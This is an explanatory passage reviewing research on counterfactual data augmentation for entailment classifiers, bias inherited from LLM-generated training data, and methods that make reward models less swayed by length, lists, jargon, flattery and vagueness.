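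Huang and colleagues (2020) later tested counterfactuals on SNLI, an entailment dataset, in *Counterfactually-Augmented SNLI Training Data Does Not Yield Better Generalization Than Unaugmented Data*. Adding counterfactuals improved results on data from other sources, but no more than adding a similar amount of ordinary data. The gain was associated with a wider variety of word sequences, and the counterfactuals sometimes made models less robust on deliberately difficult examples. Other researchers found in the same year that counterfactuals were worthwhile for question answering only if they were much cheaper to write than new examples, and that the two cost about the same.

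Joshi and He (2021) explained why in *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data*. In one of their examples, the premise describes a lady next to "her two children who are eating a pizza", and the hypothesis says that the two children are eating something. An editor changes "eating" to "drinking" in the hypothesis, which turns entailment into contradiction. Every other word in the hypothesis, including "two", now appears once with each label. But the number of children can also change the label, since "The three children near the lady are eating something" is a contradiction too. The edit therefore makes "two" look as uninformative as a spurious feature, even though it is relevant to the label.

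They formalise this with a linear model whose inputs are genuine and spurious features, both equally strong in the training data. Let a be the share of the genuine signal that the edits change. The error is the average squared difference from the ideal model's score on test data in which the spurious features no longer predict the label. Under their assumptions it works out at:

without counterfactuals: 1/6

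with counterfactuals: (1 − a) / (2(1 + a))

If the edits cover every genuine feature, a = 1 and the error is zero. If they cover a quarter of the signal, the error is 0.3, nearly twice as high as without counterfactuals. By these formulas, counterfactuals increase the error whenever a is below one half. Joshi and He give a higher threshold of about 0.77, which the formulas don't reproduce, but they also conclude that narrow edits can do harm.

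They then sorted the human edits to SNLI by type and trained RoBERTa on one type at a time. Each training set had 700 seeds and their 700 counterfactuals, and the baseline had 1,400 ordinary pairs. The columns show accuracy, in per cent, on counterfactuals of different types:

| Training data | Replaced words | Inserted words | Changed quantifiers | Changed negation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
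| Ordinary pairs | 75.2 | 74.9 | 74.4 | 69.3 |
| Counterfactuals with replaced words | 79.7 | 68.6 | 69.9 | 66.0 |
| Counterfactuals with inserted words | 67.8 | 79.3 | 66.3 | 55.0 |

Each kind of counterfactual helped on its own type of edit and hurt on the other types in the table. The pattern was weaker in question answering, where training on replaced words raised accuracy on every type of edit. With the training set size fixed, a wider mix of edit types improved accuracy on entailment data from another source. Joshi and He also found that the human counterfactuals strengthened two known biases in entailment data, one involving negation and the other involving words the two sentences share.

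Variety therefore became the goal, and LLMs were an obvious way to get it. In *CORE*, Dixit, Paranjape and colleagues (2022) retrieved naturally occurring text and put it in an LLM's prompt to suggest more varied edits. They report that this worked better than earlier augmentation methods on data from other sources, for both entailment and sentiment.

### Changing the premise with an LLM

A more recent approach chooses the edits to cancel particular words. Román Jaimes (2025), in *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in NLI via LLM-Synthesized Counterfactuals and Dynamic Balanced Sampling*, first showed how large the problem was. A small model, ELECTRA-Small, reached 89.4% accuracy on SNLI. Given only the second sentence of each pair, the hypothesis, it still reached 61.6%, although guessing gets about 33%. The remedy has six steps:

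1. Find two-word phrases in the hypotheses that predict a label. The score of a phrase w for a label l is log(count(w, l)) × log(P(l | w) / P(l)). "Nobody is" appears 1,784 times, always with "contradiction", and has the highest score for that label. Taking the logarithm of the count stops common phrases such as "in the" from topping the list.
2. Collect training pairs that contain the 20 highest-scoring phrases.
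3. Keep each hypothesis unchanged and choose a new label for the pair. Entailment becomes contradiction and the reverse, while half of the neutral pairs become each.
4. Have GPT-5 mini edit the other sentence, the premise, as little as possible to fit the new label.
5. Have GPT-5 mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash check the result, and keep it only if both accept the label, the size of the edit and the wording.
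6. Train the existing classifier further on 14,631 original pairs, their 14,631 counterfactuals and 29,262 ordinary pairs, drawing new ordinary pairs for each pass.

For example, the hypothesis "The boys are outside" followed from a premise about two boys on a trampoline. GPT-5 mini added "inside" to the premise, which changed the label to "contradiction". Joshi and He's mechanism helps here because every word of the hypothesis now appears with two labels, and a hypothesis alone shouldn't reveal the label anyway.

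Román Jaimes tested the classifier on 468 held-out examples and their counterfactuals. Consistency is the share of these for which the classifier gets both versions right. Results, in per cent, were:

| Further training | Accuracy on ordinary SNLI | Accuracy on the contrast set | Consistency |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | 89.4 | 81.6 | 63.5 |
| Originals and counterfactuals | 84.1 | 90.4 | 81.0 |
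| The same, mixed with ordinary pairs | 88.4 | 90.3 | 81.0 |

Mixing in ordinary pairs prevented most of the loss on ordinary data without reducing consistency. But the same pipeline made the training counterfactuals and the contrast set, with the same writer, prompt and judges, so part of the rise in consistency may come from learning how GPT-5 mini edits a premise. For example, because step 3 never turns a pair neutral, a model could treat any trace of an LLM edit in a premise as a sign that the label isn't "neutral", and this would work in both training and the test. A contrast set written by people would have ruled this out.

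The judges are also not fully independent, because GPT-5 mini was checking its own edits. They were told to treat each premise as a complete description of the scene, so that anything it doesn't mention is absent. Román Jaimes argues that this suits photo captions, but it could lead a strict judge to call a hypothesis contradicted when the SNLI annotators would have called it neutral. Román Jaimes also checked the test examples by hand, but gives no error rate.

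The edits suggested in the prompt are changes to the subject, the action or the setting. If most edits were of these kinds, the classifier may have learned little about quantifiers. Joshi and He found the same gap in human edits.

### The writer's own bias

LLM-written examples meant to counter one bias can add another. In *Understanding and Mitigating Bias Inheritance in LLM-based Data Augmentation on Downstream Tasks*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3.1 write short biographies for six professions. They then fine-tuned the same model on a mix of these and real biographies to recognise a person's profession. Six kinds of prompt deliberately asked for biased text, and one left gender out. With every kind of prompt, accuracy rose on biographies of men and fell on biographies of women. Predicted salaries rose for both groups, but more for men.

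The prompt without gender cues is the most relevant to ordinary augmentation. Llama's responses contained more women than men for every profession except architect, but accuracy on women's biographies fell, so counting men and women in the synthetic data would not have revealed the problem. Li and colleagues suspect that the bias comes from Llama's pre-training data. When they repeated the process for several rounds, with half of each round's data synthetic, accuracy eventually fell on both men's and women's biographies.

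The direction of the bias depends on the model. In a larger experiment with GPT-4o mini, replacing half of the real biographies with synthetic ones lowered the predicted salaries for men and raised those for women. Li and colleagues think alignment training may have made the model more sensitive to gender. They tried to reduce the bias by adding a warning to the synthetic texts, hiding words that name a group, and training with a loss that pulls synthetic and real texts together. Each method worked in some settings but not all.

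Bias can also come from the examples in the prompt. In *In-Context Bias Propagation in LLM-Based Tabular Data Generation*, Recasens, Gutierrez and colleagues (2025) gave four open models 20 to 100 example records and varied the share that linked a group to an outcome. The models' new records reproduced the skew even when it was mild. Instructions and preprocessing reduced the skew, but no single defence controlled every measure of fairness without reducing usefulness. The experiments used tables instead of text, but skewed seed texts in a prompt probably have a similar effect.

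In toxicity data, a model that swaps the group in an abusive comment may also remove the abuse. GPT-4o mini softened most of the derogatory sentences in Ferrara and colleagues' experiment. If the model removed abuse more often for some groups than for others, the copied label "toxic" would be wrong more often for those groups, and the augmentation would create the bias it was meant to remove.

### Length and style in reward models

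Since 2025, researchers have applied the same idea to reward models, which score an LLM's answers so that developers can train the LLM to give better ones. A reward model learns from pairs of answers to the same question, each labelled with the answer people preferred. The model can learn to favour answers just because they are long or well formatted.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, studied five such features: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery and vagueness. They selected training pairs in which neither answer had the feature and had GPT-4o rewrite the losing answer to add it. The new pair kept its label, so the winning answer had to beat a longer or more jargon-filled version of the loser. They then compared the reward models with the majority vote of three people on 100 test pairs per feature. The table shows how far the rate of disagreement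 changed after this training:

| Feature | Change in disagreement, percentage points |
| --- | --- |
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
| Flattery | +3.8 |
| List formatting | +4.7 |

Average disagreement fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, and almost all of the drop came from vagueness and jargon. Scores on RewardBench, a general test of reward models, hardly changed.

The two increases show where the copied label is doubtful. Adding vagueness to a bad answer won't make it good, but rewriting a losing answer as a list may make it the better one, and the old label would then be wrong. In the original training data, people chose the answer with a list in 65.5% of the pairs where only one answer had one. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute both increases to overcorrection, because the reward models' preference for lists had been about as strong as people's, and their preference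 for flattery had been weaker than people's.

Because GPT-4o rewrote only the losing answers, a reward model could learn another shortcut and mark down anything that sounds like GPT-4o. This can't easily explain the improvement on the test pairs, since both answers in those had been rewritten.

Methods that target unwanted features named in advance don't correct for the others. *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics* (Srivastava, Singh and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem with Crome, a method that combines label-changing and label-preserving examples. For the label-changing examples, an LLM lists the qualities that matter for a question, such as factual accuracy, then rewrites an answer to be better or worse on one of them. Crome labels the better version as preferred. For the label-preserving examples, it attaches two existing answers to an unrelated question and labels the pair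 a tie. For example, two answers about photosynthesis are equally useless to someone asking for a cheesecake recipe, so the reward model learns not to prefer one just because it is longer.

Srivastava and colleagues report an average gain on RewardBench of up to 5.4% in one place and up to 4.5% in another, with the largest gain, 13.2%, on safety questions. Before training, the program keeps only the new pairs that an ordinary reward model ranks wrongly or with low confidence. This selects for mislabelled pairs, as an adversarial search does. If the LLM's "worse" answer is as good as the original, the reward model will probably rank the pair with low confidence, and the pair will stay in the training set unless the separate verification step catches it.
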